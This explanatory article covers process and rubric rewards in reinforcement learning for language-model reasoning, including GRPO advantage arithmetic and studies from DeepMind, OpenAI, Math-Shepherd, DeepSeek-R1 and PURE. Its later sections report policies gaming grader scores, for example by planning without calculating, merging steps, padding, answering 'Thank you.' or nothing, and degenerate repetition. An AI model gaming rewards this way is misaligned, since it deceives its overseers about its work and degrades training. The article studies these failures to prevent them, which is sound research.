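# Rubric-based process supervision as a stabilizer of reinforcement learning for reasoning

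## How reinforcement learning for reasoning works and how it becomes unstable

In rubric-based process supervision, one language model grades the reasoning in another model's answers against written criteria, and the grades help determine what the other model learns. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Most reinforcement learning for mathematics and coding uses a much simpler reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can verify the answer by fixed rules.

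*Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's online survey of the field, credits RLVR with drastic improvements in what language models can do. But training runs that reward only the answer can stall, get worse or collapse, and grading the reasoning is one proposed remedy. Whether it works depends a lot on how training uses the grade, so it helps to know what happens in a single training step.

### One training step

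The language model being trained is called the *policy*. At each step, the training program picks a batch of problems and has the policy answer each one several times. The answers differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. One complete answer, including its reasoning, is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for the same problem form a *group*. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining rubric grades with answer checks, uses 128 problems with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts per step. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and sixteen rollouts per problem.

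Suppose the problem is to solve 3x + 5 = 20. One rollout reads: "Subtract 5 from both sides, so 3x = 15. Divide by 3, so x = 5." A checker, usually a simple program, takes the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box at the end, and returns 1 because it matches the stored answer. Another rollout also reaches 3x = 15 but then gives x = 4, so the checker returns 0. This number, the *outcome reward*, depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For programming problems, the checker runs the code against tests instead.

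The training program then converts the rewards into *advantages*, signed numbers that set how strongly training makes a rollout, or part of it, more or less likely. It then adjusts the policy so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes somewhat more probable in that context, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage somewhat less. Most recipes also use clipping, which limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the desired direction (20 per cent in Tan and colleagues' runs), moving it further in that update no longer improves the training objective. Some teams add a penalty for drifting away from an older copy of the model.

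The loop then repeats with new rollouts from the updated policy. Because the policy produces its own training data, a bad habit that earns some reward in one step will appear more often in the next batch.

### From rewards to advantages

The usual way of computing advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

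*advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

If six of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433, about −1.73. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the software's convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it gives +0.54 and −1.62.

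If all eight are correct, the mean is 1, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight are wrong. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the advantages remain zero because the numerator is zero.

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Standard deviation |
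|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division produces larger advantages on questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, as the rows for one and seven correct show. This doesn't mean that lopsided groups dominate the training, because the large advantage applies to a single rollout. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the whole group's update to the policy equals the standard deviation times the contrast between its correct and its wrong rollouts. For a given contrast, the update is therefore largest when the group is evenly split and zero when its rollouts are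 all correct or all wrong.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p and the G rollouts are independent, the probability that the group is unanimous, with every rollout correct or every rollout incorrect, is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight rollouts, this is about 10 per cent when p is 0.75 and about 66 per cent when p is 0.95. The policy therefore learns less from its training problems as it gets better at them.

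### Grading the reasoning

Here is another rollout for 3x + 5 = 20: "Multiply 3 by 5 to get 15. Subtract that from 20. So x = 5." The answer is right, but the method is invalid. For 3x + 5 = 26, it would give 11 instead of 7.

The checker still returns 1. In a group with six correct answers, this rollout gets the same +0.58 as the proper derivation. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same number, so each nonsensical line becomes more likely. *FAPO* (2025) calls correct answers reached this way "flawed positives". The rollout that ended in x = 4 has the reverse problem. Its first line, 3x = 15, is correct but gets the same −1.73 as the later mistake. Deciding which parts of a response a reward should reinforce or discourage is called *credit assignment*, and an answer-only reward does it very crudely.

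Over thousands of varied problems, the nonsense method will mostly produce wrong answers, which lower its probability, so the outcome reward does discourage it on average. The reward is less effective when a lucky guess is more likely. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) argues that this happens with multiple-choice questions, where bad reasoning has only a few answers to land on and so reaches the right one more often. The reward is even less effective against shortcuts that work reliably, such as trying 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the equation until one fits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that answer-only training favours this habit, because guessing and checking always beats giving up and earns the same reward as deriving the answer. The paper claims no causality and describes a controlled training experiment as the natural next step.

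A *process reward* is a score for the quality of the reasoning, either for each step or for the solution as a whole. The model that produces it is a *process reward model* (PRM). A PRM can be either a model trained on examples in which someone has labelled each step as good or bad, or a general-purpose language model given a rubric and asked to grade. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria or score levels, and the language model that applies it to a rollout is the *judge*.

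Tan and colleagues use a rubric with three levels. A solution gets 1 if it is completely correct and shows all its steps, 0.5 if it is generally correct but omits details or contains minor errors, and 0 if it contains fatal errors, has severe omissions or doesn't address the problem. Their judge sees the problem, a reference solution and the rollout, and writes out an analysis before it gives the score. A careful judge with that rubric might grade the algebra like this, and a PRM that scores single steps would give something like the last column:

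| Solution to 3x + 5 = 20 | Outcome reward | Rubric score | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5, so 3x = 15; divide by 3, so x = 5 | 1 | 1 | both steps good |
| 3x = 20 + 5 = 15, so x = 5 (a wrong sign on the page) | 1 | 0.5 | first step faulty, second good |
| 3 × 5 = 15; 20 − 15 = 5; so x = 5 | 1 | 0 | true arithmetic, but the answer doesn't follow |
| Subtract 5, so 3x = 15; so x = 4 | 0 | 0 or 0.5 | first step good, second wrong |

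The last row has two possible rubric scores because the judge may rate the slip as minor or fatal. If the judge gives 0.5, a wrong answer is rewarded.

Grading the reasoning can restore a training signal when every answer in a group earns the same outcome reward. If all eight answers are correct, the outcome reward provides no signal. But if the judge scores six of the solutions 1 and two of them 0.5, the mean is 0.875, the standard deviation is about 0.217, and the advantages are +0.58 for the six and −1.73 for the two. Training then favors the cleaner derivations. Scoring each step could also give some credit to a sound first line in a failed attempt.

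These are the same two numbers as before, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the scale of the scores. A correct solution with a small blemish is therefore pushed down as hard as the plainly wrong answer was earlier. This is risky because the judge may be mistaken about the two solutions, and training then pushes just as hard against sound work. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an extreme case in which two wrong answers whose rewards differ only through a length penalty get advantages of +1 and −1, however small the difference.

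The score also becomes a target during training. A checker that compares one number with another leaves very little to exploit, but a judge reads the whole text and has known biases. Wolfe lists, among others, a preference for longer answers, a preference for the judge's own writing, and trouble grading problems that the judge cannot solve itself. Training can amplify these biases. If longer rollouts score slightly higher, they get positive advantages, and the next batch is longer. DeepSeek kept neural reward models, both outcome and process, out of R1-Zero's training because they are susceptible to this kind of exploitation. It added that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline.

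### What counts as unstable

"Stable" is a loose term in this literature. Here, a training method is more stable to the extent that it avoids or delays four failures that can be observed in the records of a run.

The mildest form of instability is accuracy that peaks and then declines. Accuracy here means the share of correct final answers on test problems outside the training set, which the team measures regularly during training. A slow decline needn't ruin the run, since the team can go back to the best saved version of the model, but the training after the peak was useless or harmful.

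Tan and colleagues use the term *signal exhaustion* for the growing share of groups whose rollouts all get the same reward and so give the model nothing to learn from. Other papers write about silent groups or "advantage collapse", a confusing name because accuracy may not have collapsed. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and the accuracy can both look steady after the updates have stopped achieving much. To detect the problem, a team has to log the share of rollouts with zero advantage. Rubrics are one response, and another is to discard these groups, as the algorithm DAPO does.

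Signal exhaustion explains a plateau in accuracy more easily than a decline. A group with zero advantages doesn't change the policy, so if accuracy is falling, something else must be changing the policy, most obviously the groups whose responses still receive different rewards. If the share of zero-advantage groups rises while accuracy falls, the timing alone doesn't establish that one caused the other.

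*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. It shows up as reward rising while accuracy falls, so detecting it requires measuring the two separately. With an outcome reward, the average reward is roughly the accuracy on the training problems, so the two can hardly diverge on those problems. A judge's score can drift away from accuracy, and anyone watching only the score would think the run was going well.

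*Training collapse* is a sharp fall in accuracy during training from which the run does not recover. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use the term for an abrupt drop after a period of apparently successful training. Lee and colleagues define it as accuracy at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps, together with reasoning shorter than a set threshold, for instance 500 tokens on a benchmark of mathematics problems. The length condition suits their work on training models to be brief, but it would miss a collapse in which the answers grow longer. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a sudden drop in accuracy with a sharp change in output length in either direction. It also mentions an early warning sign, which is that the reasoning often becomes visibly odd shortly before the collapse, while the final verdict can still be right.

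Reward hacking can end in a collapse, and a slow decline can precede one, but these failures can also occur separately. This matters for claims that a rubric "stabilized" a run, because a method might fix one failure but not the others, or fix signal exhaustion but introduce reward hacking.

Judging a method's stability requires the whole accuracy curve, the share of silent groups throughout training, and the reward plotted against an accuracy measurement that the reward cannot influence. It also requires more than one run, since a collapse that depends on chance may not appear in the first. A single score per run can mislead. Suppose one run climbs to 52 per cent accuracy and then falls to 5, while another reaches 48 and stays there. A table of each run's best saved version ranks the unstable run first. A table of the last versions ranks this pair correctly, but it can still favour a method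 that finishes higher only because it learned faster early on, even if its accuracy declines just as steeply after the peak.

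## What the first studies of step-by-step feedback measured

The best-known studies comparing feedback on reasoning with feedback on answers date from 2022 and 2023, before GRPO existed. Later papers still cite them in support of grading each step, but they are weaker evidence that it stabilizes training than their reputation suggests. Most of their main results come from picking the best of many finished solutions, and the few reinforcement learning results give one accuracy per run.

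### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of test problems the model gets wrong. *Reasoning error*, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human raters estimated reasoning error from 200 such problems per model.

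In one of their math problems, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", but an answer checker would still give the solution full marks because its final answer, 12 masks in two days, is correct.

The experiments had two starting points. In the first, the model saw five worked examples in its prompt and then trained only on whether its final answers were right. In the second, it learned to imitate the full human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process-based feedback because it covers every step, so "process-based" in their headline comparison doesn't mean that anyone graded the model's own steps.

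To provide training data for a reward model, annotators compared each model solution with the problem and a reference solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. An outcome model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer, and training it required no human grading.

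The reinforcement learning was *expert iteration*, which is simpler than GRPO. The model writes many attempts, a selection rule keeps the good ones, the model trains to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. The method discards bad attempts instead of making them less likely. Uesato and colleagues tried three selection rules:

- keep solutions whose final answer is right
- write 96 solutions and keep the one with the highest score from the outcome model
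- write 96 candidates for each single step, and continue from the one with the highest score from the process model

At test time, every system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote on the final answer or by a reward model's scores.

| Training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then RL on answers | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
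| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then RL on answers | majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Prompt, then RL on answers | outcome model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | outcome model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | process model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then RL on answers | outcome model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Prompt, then RL on outcome model's scores | outcome model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then RL on outcome model's scores | outcome model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
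| Imitation, then RL on process model's scores | process model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows contain the result people usually quote. Training on answers alone gave about as many right answers as imitating full solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens of human-supplied text per problem instead of hundreds. But it left many more reasoning errors, 19.8 per cent against 11.4. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters see it, the rates are 7.9 and 4.8 per cent, and if one rater is enough, they are 31.7 and 18.0. Answer-only training has the higher rate either way. The differences of a few tenths of a point further down the table are far too small, given this noise, to support any ranking.

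The last two rows come closest to testing process rewards in reinforcement learning, and they show no visible difference between a reward model trained on human step labels and an outcome model trained without them. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome model's predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that the outcome model learned to recognize correct steps because this was easier than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The two reward models were also related, because the process model started from the outcome model's parameters and then trained on the small set of step labels.

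Both reward models beat plain answer checking as a training signal, but the process model's gain depended on how the trained model picked its answer. With a majority vote over 96 solutions, training on process scores gave a final-answer error of 17.6 per cent, against 20.2 for answer-only training. When the model wrote one solution, always choosing the most probable next token, the error was 34.4 per cent with process scores, 35.0 with answer-only training and 31.2 with the outcome model's scores.

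These results don't show whether training was stable. Each run lasted five rounds, and Uesato and colleagues kept the round with the lowest final-answer error on the test problems, which hides any decline after that round.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Six months later, OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) used models built on GPT-4 and competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, for instance subtly misleading). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

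The team mostly showed labellers solutions that had wrong final answers but that the current process model rated highly, rather than a random sample, because labelling obvious errors does little to improve a reward model. The process model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each solution. The team then retrained it on the new labels and looked for the next set of convincing wrong solutions.

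The trained process model estimates the probability that each step is correct. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, but if one drops to 0.30, the product falls to 0.28, so a single doubtful step greatly lowers a solution's score. Multiplying also penalizes longer solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 each give only 0.67.

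For the main test, one fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions for each of 500 held-out problems. Each method picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Process model | 78.2 |
| Outcome model | 72.4 |
| Majority vote | 69.6 |

The process model's lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. It also held on questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. The process model solved 72.9 per cent of these, the outcome model 63.8 and majority voting 61.3. In calculus, the outcome model did worse than majority voting, solving 68.9 per cent against 80.0.

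The two reward models had trained on different data, so the main result doesn't isolate the effect of the type of feedback. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with much smaller models, using the large process model in place of human labellers. On identical sets of solutions, they compared the large model's step labels, its single verdict on each solution, and a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size, and the single verdict clearly beat the answer check. The second finding is more useful for thinking about rubrics, because it shows that part of the benefit came from no longer rewarding right answers with bad reasoning. A grade for the whole solution can provide that part of the benefit without locating the error.

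But Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions. They call this a natural next step and deliberately leave it out. The 78 per cent measures how well a process model ranks finished solutions. It is not direct evidence that training on the same scores would be stable or would help.

When a reward model only ranks solutions, its mistakes don't change what the solutions say. Suppose it overrates solutions that begin by restating the question at length. In ranking, this bias leads to a wrong choice only on problems where such a solution is among the candidates. Training a policy on the model's scores amplifies the bias until the policy restates the question in every solution. The reward model must then grade text unlike its training data. Ranking applies a mild version of this pressure, since the top scorer among 1,860 candidates is more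 likely than average to be overrated. The OpenAI process model held up under that, but training can keep applying the pressure for thousands of steps. Later experiments tested this by training policies on PRM800K scores.

Lightman and colleagues also give a safety argument. Process supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, and makes its reasoning easier to follow, whereas outcome supervision rewards any route to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues had earlier gone further, arguing that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its merits, a later shift in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. Uesato and colleagues present this as an untested motivation, and add that a model's written reasoning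 need not match its internal computation. The argument also depends on the grader, because if a policy learns to write steps that merely look sound to a flawed reward model, training no longer reinforces reasoning that people endorse.

### Labels without human graders

Few teams can pay for 800,000 human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, produced step labels automatically from problems with known answers. They cut a solution off after a step, had a second language model, the completer, finish it several times, and checked the final answers. A "hard" label marks the step as good if at least one continuation gets the right answer, and a "soft" label is the fraction that do. With eight continuations per step, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

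Such a label measures the completer's chance of success from that point, not whether the step is valid. For example, the nonsense solution to 3x + 5 = 20 begins "Multiply 3 by 5 to get 15". A completer may continue the nonsense and reach 5, or ignore the line and solve the equation properly, and the line gets a good label in both cases. A valid but difficult first step gets a bad label if the completer can't finish the solution, though the same step might get a good label with a stronger completer.

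Sampling more continuations can also make hard labels less accurate. Suppose a wrong step leaves a 10 per cent chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one continuation succeeds, so that the step is labelled correct, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, with four continuations and 57 per cent with eight. On 160 GSM8K steps that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, the hard labels were right 86 per cent of the time with four continuations and less often with more. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew, but the team found little difference in the resulting reward models and trained on hard labels for convenience.

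Math-Shepherd calls its model a "process reward model", but it is close to what Uesato and colleagues called an outcome model. Both learn to predict, from a partial solution, whether the final answer will be right. Math-Shepherd tries several endings for each step, while the earlier method used one.

Unlike the OpenAI study, *Math-Shepherd* includes reinforcement learning, using Proximal Policy Optimization with a reward at the end of every step. This training raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. Training on an outcome model's scores instead raised it to 81.8 and 31.3 per cent. The three results ranked in the same order on both benchmarks for a second model, LLaMA2-7B. This is evidence that step scores can improve a policy, but the study compared them with a learned outcome model, not an answer checker,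 and it reports one accuracy per run with no training curve.

The most revealing results on stability come from a side experiment in which Wang and colleagues had the reward models choose among 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems, before and after the policy trained on the process model's scores.

| Method of choosing | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.1 | 42.3 |
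| Outcome model | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| Process model | 37.3 | 41.1 |

As the policy improved, the process model went from the best way of choosing among its answers to the worst. Wang and colleagues think that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. Reward hacking could also explain this, since training would favour the errors that the process model misses. The outcome model is a useful control because the policy never trained on its scores. It fell below the majority vote too, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation better, although two reward models with the same base model and training solutions may miss the same errors. On the easier GSM8K, both reward models stayed slightly ahead of the vote.

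The reward model's size also affected accuracy, even when the policy was not trained. Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions when the reward model had 70 billion parameters, but fell when it had 7 billion, because more candidates meant more chances to find a wrong solution with a high score. A small reward model ranking a large model's solutions did worse than majority voting. These results suggest that a fixed grader suits a policy of a certain strength and style, both of which change during reinforcement learning.

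### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and given up on them. Its listed affiliations show that *Math-Shepherd* had come partly from the same company. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what a single step is.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
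3. A model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it is costly, the same concerns that kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero.

DeepSeek says process models are good at reranking solutions and guiding a search, as the OpenAI results show. But it reports that in large-scale reinforcement learning, the advantages were small relative to the extra computation. It gives no measurements for its failed attempt, and says the failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

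By then answer-only training was also doing very well. R1-Zero solved 95.9 per cent of the 500 MATH problems from the OpenAI study, averaged over single attempts. The process model had needed 1,860 candidates per problem to reach 78.2 per cent. R1-Zero started from a much stronger base model, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of feedback, but it shows why a laboratory might do without process rewards.

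"Inevitably" is too strong as a general claim, because the policies of Uesato and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues both improved when trained on learned step scores. But those runs were short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, so they may have ended before any hacking became visible. DeepSeek did see hacking with another kind of learned reward, which came from a model of human preferences. It used this reward for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training, because longer use risked reward hacking.

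Using a language model to give the whole solution one score against a rubric avoids the first objection, because nobody has to decide where a step begins or ends. However, a single score doesn't show where the error is, and applying the rubric step by step brings back the problem of dividing the solution into steps.

A prompted judge partly answers the second objection. It needs no large set of step labels for training, but it still has to recognize a wrong step. A general model may do this better than a specialized one. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing process reward models generalized poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. A reference solution may also help the judge, as it helped DeepMind's annotators. Someone still has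 to compare the judge's grades with human ones, but that takes hundreds or thousands of labels rather than 800,000.

A rubric doesn't resolve the concern about reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned step verifier brings back the gameability that RLVR had removed at the answer level, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on process scores can exploit systematic flaws in the model that produces them. A prompted judge is also a neural network, with flaws that a policy could exploit. DeepSeek found that a language model resisted hacking when it compared an answer with a known correct one, particularly when the answer was short and well defined. But the method generalized poorly to open-ended tasks and long-form writing, which are more like grading a page of reasoning.

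Repairing the rubric is faster than retraining a reward model, since rewriting a criterion takes minutes. But the team has to notice the exploit first, and in the meantime the judge has to read every rollout, which means 1,024 solutions per training step at the batch size Tan and colleagues use.

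## Turning step scores into a training signal

DeepSeek's experience doesn't show how much of the trouble with process rewards comes from the models that produce them and how much from the way training uses the scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute most of it to the way training uses the scores. They trained the same policy in two ways on scores from one PRM. Training collapsed at training step 25 when they summed the step scores, which is the standard method, but stayed stable for more than 200 training steps when they used the lowest step score instead.

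### Why adding up step rewards misleads training

Reinforcement learning usually credits each action, here a reasoning step, with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, sometimes with a discount for distant ones. This total is the step's *return*, and training turns returns into advantages by subtracting a baseline, such as an average over the other rollouts in the group. Summing rewards works well in a video game, where a move that sets up later points deserves some credit for them and more points are always better, but adding a sound step doesn't always make a solution better.

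Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of a solution 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5, where the negative score marks an error. Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum rule, which gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score as its return, and gives later steps 0. The table compares the two rules on the original solution and on a padded version, in which the policy has added a harmless closing sentence that the PRM scores 0.8.

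| Step | Score | Sum | Sum, padded | Minimum | Minimum, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (padding) | 0.8 | – | 0.8 | – | 0 |

Under summation, the wrong step's return is only just negative because the good score after it offsets most of the penalty. Padding at the end raises every return by 0.8, which makes the wrong step's return positive. If the policy puts the extra sentence at the start instead, the other steps keep their original returns, but the extra sentence gets a return of 2.2. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the incentive to pad, since a padded rollout still scores higher than an unpadded one in the same group. Under the minimum rule, the extra sentence gets a return of 0 at the end and −0.6 at the start, and it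 never raises another step's return.

PRMs can rank solutions well and still ruin a training run, partly because training usually optimizes a different quantity from the one that worked for ranking. Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step probabilities, and others have used the lowest step score. An extra step can't raise either of these. The usual training recipe sums the step scores, so any extra step with a positive score raises the total.

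Under the minimum rule, the first two steps in the example get −0.6 even though they are sound. Cheng and colleagues accept this because those steps led the policy to the error, and because an outcome reward also lowers the probability of every step in a wrong solution. But the rule loses some of the precise credit assignment that made step scores attractive. Later methods try to recover it by crediting steps according to rubric items.

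### Training with the minimum rule

Cheng and colleagues call their method PURE, for Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning. It keeps the usual code for adding up rewards and transforms the step scores first:

*transformed score of step i = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ ÷ T)*

Here rᵢ is the original score, and the sum runs over all the steps in the solution. The exponential terms act as weights that add up to 1, with the largest on the lowest score. The temperature, T, sets how unequal the weights are. PURE uses a temperature of 0.1, which gives the wrong step in the example over 99.99 per cent of the weight, so the transformed scores are almost exactly 0, 0, −0.6 and 0. Adding these up from each step to the end gives the returns of the minimum rule. At a temperature of 1, the wrong step gets only 54 per cent of the weight, and the returns are about −0.02, −0.13, −0.23 and +0.09. Cheng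 and colleagues also tried temperatures of 0.01 and 1, but 0.1 worked best.

They built their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and trained it on PRM800K, OpenAI's human step labels. It was a good PRM for its time, so an unusually weak grader is unlikely to explain why summation failed. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, against a previous best of 56.5. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one for 62.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 57.4 per cent for a majority vote.

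The team then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, with 64 problems per training step and eight rollouts per problem. One set of runs used only process rewards, another used only outcome rewards, and a third used process rewards throughout plus outcome rewards for a random tenth of the problems (about 800). All runs with process rewards used the minimum rule. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

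| Policy | Before training | Process rewards only | Outcome rewards only | Process rewards plus a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Using process rewards alone worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, runs with process rewards needed only about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the accuracy of the outcome-only run. That comparison doesn't count training the PRM or using it to score every rollout.

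Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed step scores failed, even when the run also had correct answers for a tenth of the problems. That run and the one using process rewards alone both collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 their average accuracy was around 30 per cent, well below the untrained policy's 39.5 per cent.

The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At step 270 of the run with process rewards alone, the policy's process scores rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. The team logged that share but didn't use it for training. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied only on the PRM. Their results come from the best saved version of each policy, so the 49.3 doesn't describe the policy at the end of training.

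Adding answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the size of the accuracy gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the rise from 49.3 to 53.3 per cent comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy went from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy averages 46.0 per cent with the added answers, 45.4 with process rewards alone and 45.3 with outcome rewards alone. The gains on the other two policies are spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

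### Three ways to exploit the scores

One hack was to plan a solution without carrying it out. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, a policy wrote seven steps describing which identities to apply and, finally, adding up the results, but it never calculated anything. The PRM had scored planning steps higher than calculations, perhaps because a general plan contains little that can be wrong. Summing the step scores turned this difference into large positive advantages for planning and negative ones for attempts to solve the problem. The minimum rule remedies this hack because high scores for a plan can't make up for a bad calculation. Cheng and colleagues add that favouring a pattern isn't always harmful, since checking one's work is also a pattern.

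In the second hack, the policy wrote its entire solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that PURE uses to separate steps. It did this because the baseline subtracted the average step reward of the other rollouts once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.5, a solution with ten steps loses 1.0 and ends up at −0.5, while a solution with one step loses 0.1 and ends up at 0.4. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum permitted length, so splitting a solution into more steps no longer increases the amount subtracted.

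The third hack was the most common when training relied only on the PRM. The policy answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This PRM scores a step using only the question and the text before it, so the score of a polite opening doesn't reflect whether the response ends there. The minimum rule doesn't prevent this either, because a reply with one harmless sentence contains no bad step to lower its score.

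Cheng and colleagues dealt with the empty replies by adding outcome rewards, which an empty reply can't earn. They also suggested a generative PRM, a language model that writes out its assessment, but didn't test one. A judge that reads the whole response before grading it should at least detect that the solution is missing.

### A collapse that the answer checker didn't prevent

Outcome rewards also miss some problems. In a separate run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the minimum rule and some correct answers, but doubled the process rewards. Accuracy and reward fell sharply at step 365.

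Until step 360, the wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than the correct ones, and training was stable. At step 361, the answer checker began accepting some long and highly repetitive responses. These earned full reward, so training made repetition more likely. The policy collapsed within five updates of the first warning sign, at one update per training step.

The team tried giving such responses a reward of 0 even when the answer was right. They identified these responses with a program that measured how much of the text repeated earlier text word for word. The penalty didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program couldn't detect. The PRM could in principle have detected this, but its training data contained no such repetition.

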